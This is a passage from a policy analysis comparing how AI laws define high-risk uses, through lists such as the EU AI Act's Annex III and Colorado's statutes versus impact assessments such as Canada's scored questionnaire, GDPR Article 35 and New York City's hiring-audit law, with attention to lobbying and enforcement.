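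Microsoft got more of what it wanted. It backed Parliament's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, but wanted companies to assess themselves and show the assessment only when an authority asked. The final text is close to that, apart from the duty to register. However, the member states had never accepted Parliament's plan for notifying authorities in advance, and might have rejected it even if Microsoft had not objected. It is also hard to tell how much effect OpenAI's 2022 paper on text generators had, because Axel Voss's party opposed that entry too.

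The clearest link between a request and a change comes from Brazil, where the rapporteur removed protections against mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. Even this change affected duties and did not alter the list of high-risk uses. Most deletions appear in the drafts without a reason or a sponsor's name.

Better proof of lobbying's influence would need comparisons like those in Logeart (2025), a statistical study of EU lobbying. It matched organisations that had access to policymakers with similar ones that didn't, and found that those with access were more likely to succeed, especially if they had many meetings or high-level contacts. It then used changes of personnel between terms of office to examine why, and concluded that political connections mattered more than information or the quality of the organisation. The method needs many organisations and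 many outcomes, so it would be hard to apply to Annex III, which has 25 entries. Nearly every large technology company also had access, which leaves few similar companies without it for comparison.

Another approach compares texts. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matched lobbyists' position papers with members' speeches and amendments, using 104,996 amendments to 347 laws from the eighth parliamentary term, which ended in 2019. For part of the analysis, the researchers kept only the 88,853 amendments that change an article without deleting it. Text comparison is seriously limited for studying high-risk lists, where the question is often who got a line removed, because a deletion contains no borrowed wording to find. Some material from the AI Act negotiations is still promising. During the trilogues, Meta sent governments a 134-page document with the three institutions'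 texts in columns and its own wording in a fourth. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the document from Sweden, along with papers from Google and Microsoft.

Two master's theses that used the Commission's consultation offer a different reading. Loehr's *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Lund, 2022) used automated text analysis and found that civil society groups, though the smaller coalition, had more success than expected. It predates the later bargaining over entries. Lake's *What Survives Legalisation* (Leiden, 2026) compared submissions from 2020 with the Act adopted in 2024. Demands that drafters could turn into workable duties, such as oversight and administrative responsibility, survived more visibly than broad ethical claims or talk of strategy. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering" and rejects lobbying capture as the explanation.

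The filtering argument explains why the Act consists of lists and paperwork, but not why one well-drafted entry survived and another was dropped. Parliament's text on recommender systems was precise, with a threshold of 45 million users, and it was still dropped. Lake did not measure lobbying, so it remains a possible explanation. By contrast, Pandit, Mitra and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI industry has gained unprecedented economic and political power. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events. News coverage can document tactics, but it is poor evidence of whether a tactic changed a clause.

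### How wording moves an entry

How much an entry covers depends on its verb, how much influence a system must have over a decision, and what the entry exempts. Companies that cannot get a heading removed can try to change these details instead, and outsiders are less likely to notice those changes. California's privacy agency, for example, kept employment on its list but stopped covering software that only assists a human decision.

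The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. With several partner companies it worked out a classification method, then applied it to 106 systems from a public library, grouped into ten business functions such as purchasing and human resources. For each system the researchers asked four questions:

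1. Does it meet the bill's definition of AI?
2. Does the bill apply to it?
3. Is it banned?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

They classified 19 systems as high-risk and 44 as low-risk, thought one might be banned, and could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how authorities treated the unclear cases. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%.

The uncertainty varied by type of system. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, because the recruitment and worker management entries describe what such software does. Thirteen of the fourteen marketing systems were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear.

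Some of the uncertainty came from amendments meant to make entries more precise. By then, the drafts limited the task allocation entry to systems that assign tasks "based on individual behavior or personal traits". appliedAI could not say whether that covered a system that plans delivery routes for the gas supplier Linde. The system directs drivers, but it analyses the behaviour of pub owners and their customers. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom uses AI to send each call to the agent best suited to it. That is closer to what the legislators had in mind, but it was still unclear whether the entry covered it.

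The words "on behalf of", which the Council had added to the police entries to cover contractors, caused similar doubts. Banks are legally required to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that uses AI to do so is acting on behalf of the police. It raised the same question about an auditor's risk tool and software that checks staff expenses.

Some of appliedAI's examples are strained. It marked a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi as unclear because the bot tailors its advice to the user and then gives instructions, such as how to peel a pineapple. No authority is likely to treat a home cook as an employee receiving tasks. appliedAI itself reported that, after discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases might turn out to be low-risk. Its sample is also limited to internal business functions, so it offers little evidence about policing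 or border control. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not account for the Article 6(3) exception and leans towards Germany and industry.

A newer study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, found fewer doubtful cases. It could not classify 69 of 628 start-ups (11%), and it rated 25.4% of the rest high-risk. The two studies' samples differ too much to show how far the final wording resolved the doubtful cases. The start-ups' high-risk share is well above the Commission's range. The 18% in the 2023 study is only slightly above it, but would be further above if many of the unclear cases also count as high-risk. Such doubtful cases may help explain why business groups kept asking for narrower definitions. A sentence explaining "on behalf of" could matter more to a bank with a fraud-detection system than the removal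 of an entire police entry.

### Ministries, regulators and governors

Police uses stayed on the EU's list mainly because high-risk status was a compromise between Parliament, which wanted bans, and the member states, which wanted to keep using the systems. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, governments asked for broad exceptions for law enforcement and national security and were unlikely to give way. Interior ministries had influence in the Council that no company had, because their governments voted on the text. The same compromise added the two new biometric entries.

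Colorado's bill contained no ban on police AI to bargain over, so taking criminal justice off the list left courts and parole boards without duties under the law. The theory of concentrated costs would suggest the reverse for the EU, where the organised opponents of strict rules had reason to keep the entry.

Liberties, a civil liberties group, describes the EU AI Act's protections as full of far-reaching exceptions, especially for law enforcement and migration. It says the negotiators finished in a rush and left gaps for the Commission to fill with delegated acts and guidelines. The rush was due to the coming European elections. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory warned that the Act might fail if the institutions did not agree before the vote in June 2024. The draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems took up many of the open questions, and the consultation on them ran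 until 23 June 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026)).

Academic studies support the view that the institutions had their own preferences. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto traced the protection of fundamental rights through successive drafts and found that the EU institutions differed broadly over what threat AI posed and how to deal with it. In *Risk regulation and governance of Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, Justo-Hanani (2022) used the same method, process tracing, to study the wider reform of AI policy since 2017. Both studies cover rights protection and policy in general, so neither can establish why a given entry stayed.

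An existing regulator or law makes an entry easier to remove. The EU dropped recommender systems when the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess them. Colorado's 2026 law leaves most hospitals and health plans to federal privacy law, although that law was not written to detect discrimination by AI. Brazil is an exception. Its Senate removed recommendation systems when the country had no platform law to cover them, and used Article 77 to reserve the subject for a future law. Senators' fear of censorship explains that removal better than overlap with existing law does.

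Governors influence lists mostly by threatening to veto the whole bill. Colorado's and Virginia's governors cannot strike a single type of decision from a bill's list, so a sponsor facing a veto has to guess how much to give up. In Connecticut, Governor Lamont's veto threats defeated two broad bills, and their sponsor then succeeded with a list limited to employment. Brazil's president could veto a single numbered entry, but no bill has reached that stage.

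Legislative calendars seldom determine which entries are kept and which are dropped. Canada's content class and employment class both lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and Brazil's October 2026 elections came before the Chamber had voted on any of the Senate's twelve entries. Deadlines push legislators towards changes they can agree on quickly. With weeks or months left before the duties in their laws were to start, the EU and Colorado found it easier to move a date or cut a duty than to reopen the headings one by one.

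### ChatGPT and other shocks

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a limited effect on the lists. The European Parliament's negotiators had already proposed an entry for text generators. The publicity around ChatGPT mainly drew opposition to that entry, and Parliament chose separate duties for foundation models instead. Canada and Brazil also put general-purpose or generative AI under separate rules.

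General-purpose models were hard to fit into a list of uses in any case, because their purpose depends on the customer, whereas a legislator can name the purpose of a hiring tool. Listing all such models as high-risk would have burdened harmless uses, but omitting them all would have left their developers without duties. A separate set of rules therefore suited legislators even where no company had asked for it.

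Two studies attribute the later weakening of those separate duties to European start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" by working through their own governments. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reaches a similar conclusion from policy documents, company papers and meeting records. In Wang's account, legislators resisted the large American companies until June 2023 but gave way by December, after the start-ups had won over France, Germany and Italy. This timing fits the duties on foundation models better than it fits the list, because Parliament had dropped its entry on text generators before June.

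After the Act passed, lobbying on general-purpose AI moved to the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers, including 15 US companies, were invited to special workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups, publishers and small firms had limited access (Euronews (2025)).

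Scandals over public benefits may have done more to shape the lists. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that biased algorithms in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Benefits have been on the EU's list since the first draft, and Colorado's 2026 law names them, although it cut most of the duties. The harm had already happened, the victims were easy to picture, and no industry depended on keeping government benefit decisions unregulated.

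## Listing uses or assessing impacts

Most legislators who argued over individual entries had already accepted that their law would contain a list. They could instead have required each organisation to assess how its own system might affect people. Canada's federal departments have worked this way since 2019, and EU data-protection law has required a similar assessment since 2018.

Which approach holds up better politically depends on how you measure it. A legislature may not enact a provision, or a later government may postpone or replace it. Its scope may shrink while its headings stay the same, and the people it binds may ignore it. A law can avoid one of these problems and still have another. Colorado's legislature passed its 2024 law comfortably, but no company ever had to obey it. New York City's law on hiring tools has been in force since 2023, but few employers show any sign of complying.

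Colorado dropped its requirement to carry out impact assessments in 2026. This is weak evidence against using assessments to decide what a law covers, as Canada does, because Colorado never used them for that purpose.

### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did. "Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk" is close to a rule, and "software that seriously affects people is high-risk" is close to a standard.

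Rules tend to suit conduct that happens often, because lawmakers work out the answer once and everyone can then use it. Suppose a list entry costs F to work out, and each of N companies would spend a to look it up or b to find the answer itself under a general standard. The entry is cheaper overall if F + Na < Nb, or N > F ÷ (b − a). With invented figures of €2 million for F, €500 for a and €5,000 for b, the entry is cheaper once there are at least 445 companies. Hiring software easily passes that mark, but a tool that only a few dozen hospitals would ever buy does not. Legislators therefore have a reason other than lobbying to list recruitment.

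The calculation ignores the cost of entries that catch harmless tools or miss harmful ones.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Critics of high-risk lists often confuse the two. When the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that the seven classes had no materiality threshold, it was objecting that the list was crude and asking for a more precise one. The EU answered the same complaint by adding the Article 6(3) exception and kept its list.

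An impact assessment fits neither type neatly. The company has to work out the answer before it acts, as it would under a rule, but it writes the answer itself, and a regulator may later reject it.

### The case for each technique

The best argument for a list is that people outside the company can use it. A rejected job applicant or a journalist can read Annex III and see that it includes recruitment. An authority inspecting a vendor only has to show that the tool does a listed task. Under general criteria, it would have to rebut the vendor's own judgement of how serious the harm might be. Deletions from a list are also easy to see, so Brazilian campaigners knew to ask the Chamber to restore credit assessment.

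A list also gives companies certainty in central cases such as hiring, but much less elsewhere. For example, appliedAI could not classify many of the systems it studied.

A general duty to assess impacts covers uses that no legislator foresaw, from the first day and without an amendment. It can also match duties to actual harm. Two employers might buy the same ranking tool, one to hire seasonal fruit pickers, where it accepts almost every applicant, and the other to fill 20 places on a graduate scheme with 5,000 applicants. Both would have the same duties under a list, while an assessment could take into account how many people lose out and whether they have other chances. The drawback is that the organisation assesses its own use of the system, and it usually wants to go ahead.

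Some rights groups object to grading risk at all. Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI based on rights rather than risk, because a person whose rights an AI system violates has the same claim whatever the system's risk class. Martin Ebers makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act is not risk-based enough.

The rights objection to lists is strongest on remedies. Brazil's Senate limited the right to an explanation to high-risk systems, so removing a use from the list also removes that right for the people affected. The objection is weaker on documentation and testing, because no authority can inspect every system and each must choose which to inspect first. Rights groups have also defended lists in practice, in both the EU and Brazil.

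### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the clearest working example of assessment used to set duties. It is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, so Parliament never voted on it. It applies to "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The department must complete the questionnaire before the system goes into use and publish the result. These are the main duties at each level:

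| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | One expert | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | Two experts | Notice and published documentation | Human | Deputy head of the department |
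| IV, very high | 76–100% | Two experts | Notice and published documentation | Human | Treasury Board |

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives every answer for a model that sorts old unemployment insurance claims. About 300,000 claims a year need recalculating because new information has arrived. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and send the others to officers. The answers scored as follows:

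| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, the service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer's decision | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| "Little to no impact" on each of five subjects, such as rights, health and economic interests | 5 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
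| The data come from several sources, and the system connects to others | 8 |
| Security class of the data, who controls them and who collected them | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

In the May 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximum score was 126, so a score of 30 is 24%, or Level I. A department can deduct 15% from its score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The safeguards here earned 29 out of 46, or 63%, so the deduction did not apply.

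The result depended on a few judgements. The department answered that the stakes were not very high and that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they were unemployed people waiting for the right benefit. In an immigration assessment on the same version of the form, answering "yes" to the high-stakes question added four points. Four more points here would have raised the score to 34, or 27%, and put the model in Level II. The department would then have needed a published expert review, a public notice and individual explanations for people denied a benefit. By the department's account, the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and its worst error is to close the claim of someone owed more money. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, which measure privacy and technical complexity better than the harm of a wrong decision.

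The immigration case, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) from Canada's federal immigration department (IRCC), concerned tools for processing work permit applications. The tools approve the eligibility of routine applicants and pass difficult files to officers, who make every final decision. The tools scored 52 points, or 41%, which is Level II. IRCC built them entirely from rules written by staff, without machine learning.

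The EU's list would probably reverse these results. Immigration applications are on the list, but the work-permit tools would fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. The benefits model uses machine learning to help decide whether someone's benefit changes, so it would probably be on the list at first, and it would be hard to exempt if it profiles claimants. Neither result is obviously wrong, but a person's protection can depend more on the technique a tool uses than on the harm it could do.

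The May 2026 edition of the questionnaire, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, up from 51 questions in 2024. Officials can change which systems fall into each level by adding questions or changing weights, which attracts far less attention than removing a use such as credit from a statute. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer is to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a system can be placed at a lower level because the department knows too little about it.

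The directive has lasted seven years and been revised several times, and by December 2023 IRCC alone had published seven assessments. Departments' compliance is harder to judge. In a consultation paper for its third review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed scope, peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the challenges. The Treasury Board decides any consequences for breaking the rules, and it is part of the same government as the departments.

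### Data protection and its lists

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the impact of processing personal data when the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It also names three cases that always need an assessment, including extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. National data-protection authorities must each publish a list of other processing that needs an assessment, and may publish a list of processing that does not.

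An employer in Munich that rejects applicants largely because of an automated score probably needs an impact assessment now, although the AI Act's duties for the same tool do not start until December 2027.

Article 35 of the GDPR is the longest test of combining a list with a general duty and letting regulators add to the list. The argument for this combination is that legislators settle the most important cases in public, regulators add new ones without a new law, and the general duty covers the rest. By the same reasoning, it should be hard to repeal, because companies can look up whether most uses are covered and campaigners know where to ask for additions. Article 35 has applied since May 2018 and has not been repealed.

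Companies working in several countries had to consult several national lists. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, draw up EU-wide lists, a template and a method, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The authorities welcomed common lists but wanted the board to control them, the legal news site Lexgo reported. In May 2026 the Council of the EU was still redrafting the proposal. The legislators who chose assessment therefore ended up negotiating over who writes the list, much as the AI Act's negotiators did over Article 7.

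### A treaty with no list

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The text published by PACE, the organisation's parliamentary assembly, requires measures "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and probable the harm is, and it has no list of high-risk uses.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified the convention. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so it will carry out a treaty based on graduated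 assessment largely through a law based on a list of high-risk uses.

A companion method, HUDERIA, explains how to do the assessment. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. For the ranking tool, a team would first identify who might lose out, such as older applicants, and check whether past hiring data carried a known bias. It would then judge each possible harm by four variables:

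- its scale, or how serious a lost job is for the applicant
- its scope, or how many applicants the tool ranks and for how long
- its reversibility, since a rejected person can apply elsewhere but not for the same vacancy
- its probability, from tests or from experience with similar tools

If the team finds only insignificant or unlikely harm, it can stop there. HUDERIA does not specify how to combine the variables, so two careful teams could reach different answers about the same tool.

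HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's optional method for assessing impacts, also includes an illustrative table of sensitive sectors. The table covers employment, policing, migration and financial services, as well as smart homes, farming and online content moderation. EU and Brazilian legislators dropped their entries on the closely related subject of content recommendation. The Council of Europe could include so many sectors partly because listing them creates no duties.

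### The American bills

In the United States, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke have promoted an Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, with new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to require impact assessments of automated systems and of "augmented critical decision processes", meaning important decisions that such systems help to make. Companies would send the agency summary reports, and there would be a public repository. The bill would leave state laws in place.

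The bill also has to define which decisions are critical. EPIC, which has supported every version, lists education, employment, utilities, finances, health care, housing and legal services, along with "similarly consequential decisions". This is close to Colorado's list, with an open-ended category added. A company would need to check the list to know whether it had to assess anything.

No version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act has become law. The legislation tracker LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the Senate bill as in committee in September 2026. The House version, which had 31 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones, was also in committee. A lack of Republican votes may be holding the sponsors back more than the choice between lists and assessments, since Congress has not passed a broad list either.

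### New York City's law on one use

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers only automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and they have given the required notices. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after the agency had proposed a rule and revised it twice, each time after a hearing.

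The audit mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum, so a low ratio does not by itself stop the employer from using the tool.

The law applies only if the tool's score substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The final rule defines this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews the ten highest-ranked candidates is covered, but one whose recruiters give the ranking less weight than work experience is not. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered.

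*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that students checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice about the tool. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit, which may mean that the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

The enforcing agency did little to find out which. The state's chief auditor, the Comptroller, called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which also mentions poor handling of complaints. Among 32 companies, the auditors found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The consultancy DCI Consulting reported that the agency had promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

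The law should have been easy to enforce because it covered only one clearly named use, but the influence threshold and a passive agency removed much of that advantage. Illinois imposes a simpler duty in the same field. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise.

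### Ten measures, four tests

| Measure | Enacted | In force | Scope | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: list, exception and delegated power | 2024 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 21 uses grew to 25; definitions narrowed | Too early |
| Colorado, 2024: list with assessments | 2024 | Replaced before it applied | Ten kinds of decision cut to eight | Never applied |
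| Colorado, 2026: list with notices | 2026 | From January 2027 | Seven kinds; higher threshold | Too early |
| Canada's AIDA: undefined class, then a list | No | No | Never settled | Never applied |
| Brazil's Bill 2338: list with assessments | Senate only | No | 14 uses cut to 12 | Never applied |
| Canada's directive: scored assessment | 2019, by the government alone | Yes | No list to cut; scoring changes | Partly |
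| GDPR Article 35: assessment with lists | 2016 | Since 2018 | Stable; national lists added | Hard to see, as companies need not publish |
| US Algorithmic Accountability bills | No, after four attempts | No | Decisions named in the bill | Never applied |
| Council of Europe convention: graduated measures | 21 signatories, one ratification | No | No list in the treaty | Too early |
| New York City's Local Law 144: one use with audits | 2021 | Enforced since July 2023 | Limited by the influence threshold | Audits from 18 of 391 employers |

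Legislators writing AI laws have enacted lists more readily than general duties to assess. Assessment duties have stayed in force longer, for seven years in Canada and eight under Article 35 of the GDPR, while neither the EU's list nor Colorado's has yet bound any company. Both approaches can lose scope, though the loss is easier to see when a list drops an entry in public than when officials reweight a question in a scored assessment. The only reliable counts of compliance come from New York, where compliance was poor, and from the assessments that Canadian departments publish about themselves.

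### Do costly duties explain the difference?

Companies may fight expensive duties and care much less about how a law defines its scope. Ten state bills from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough test. Five of them, in their final form, combined a list with heavy duties such as compliance programmes, assessments or reasonable care: Colorado's 2024 law, Virginia's HB 2094, Texas's HB 1709, Connecticut's 2024 bill and California's AB 2930. None is in force or due to take effect. The other five had light duties, and three of those became law, in Colorado, Connecticut and Texas. Colorado's law covers seven kinds of decision, Connecticut's covers a single field and Texas's has no list. This pattern suggests that the expense of the duties matters more than how a law defines its scope.

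In two states, lightening a bill's duties was not enough to get it passed. Connecticut's 2025 bill lost most of its duties but never reached a House vote, and California's AB 1018 stalled after its sponsor had dropped the assessments and audits.

California's privacy rules are a more serious problem for the cost explanation, because the agency shortened its list but kept the risk assessments, the reverse of what Colorado did. Article 35 of the GDPR also binds private companies and has survived. In both cases the assessment is part of privacy law, and a specialist regulator was already in charge. Companies may resist an extra form less when they already send similar ones to the same regulator, though two examples are thin evidence.

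Another explanation is based on who has to carry out the assessments. Canada's directive binds only the federal administration. Connecticut's House unanimously passed a 2023 requirement to assess AI in the state government, while the state's later attempts to regulate companies failed until their sponsor limited them. A government that imposes assessments on its own departments faces no opposition from trade associations and no veto threat from its own leader. It also has less reason to punish itself. This explanation fits Canada and Connecticut well but doesn't account for Article 35 or California.

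What happened in the EU only partly supports the cost explanation. Business groups got the duties postponed and some definitions narrowed, but legislators kept the assessments, the technical documentation and the list. Repeal may simply be harder in the EU, where it needs a new majority in both the Parliament and the Council, than in a state legislature that can replace a statute in under two weeks.

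### Too few cases

Only Canada's directive uses a general impact assessment to sort AI systems into classes, and it has never applied to a private company. No government has used a list and a scored assessment side by side for the same companies. Any difference in how well the two techniques have worked could therefore also come from differences in duties, institutions and, in Canada's case, who is regulated.

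The ten measures in the table are not independent. Brazil's jurists worked from the EU's draft, and Colorado's sponsor wrote his bill in parallel with Connecticut's. If the shared design had a flaw, its repeated failure would be one piece of evidence, not several. The tally of ten state bills also depends on a rough sorting into heavy and light duties, and reclassifying two or three of them would change how strong that evidence is.

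A technique can also survive politically without preventing harm. The unemployment insurance assessment records what officials expected their model to do, but not how many people lost money because it closed their claims. New York's count shows that 18 employers published an audit, but not whether they treated applicants more fairly. A better comparison would follow similar systems under each technique and count wrongful refusals. Nobody can do that for the EU's list before the high-risk duties begin.
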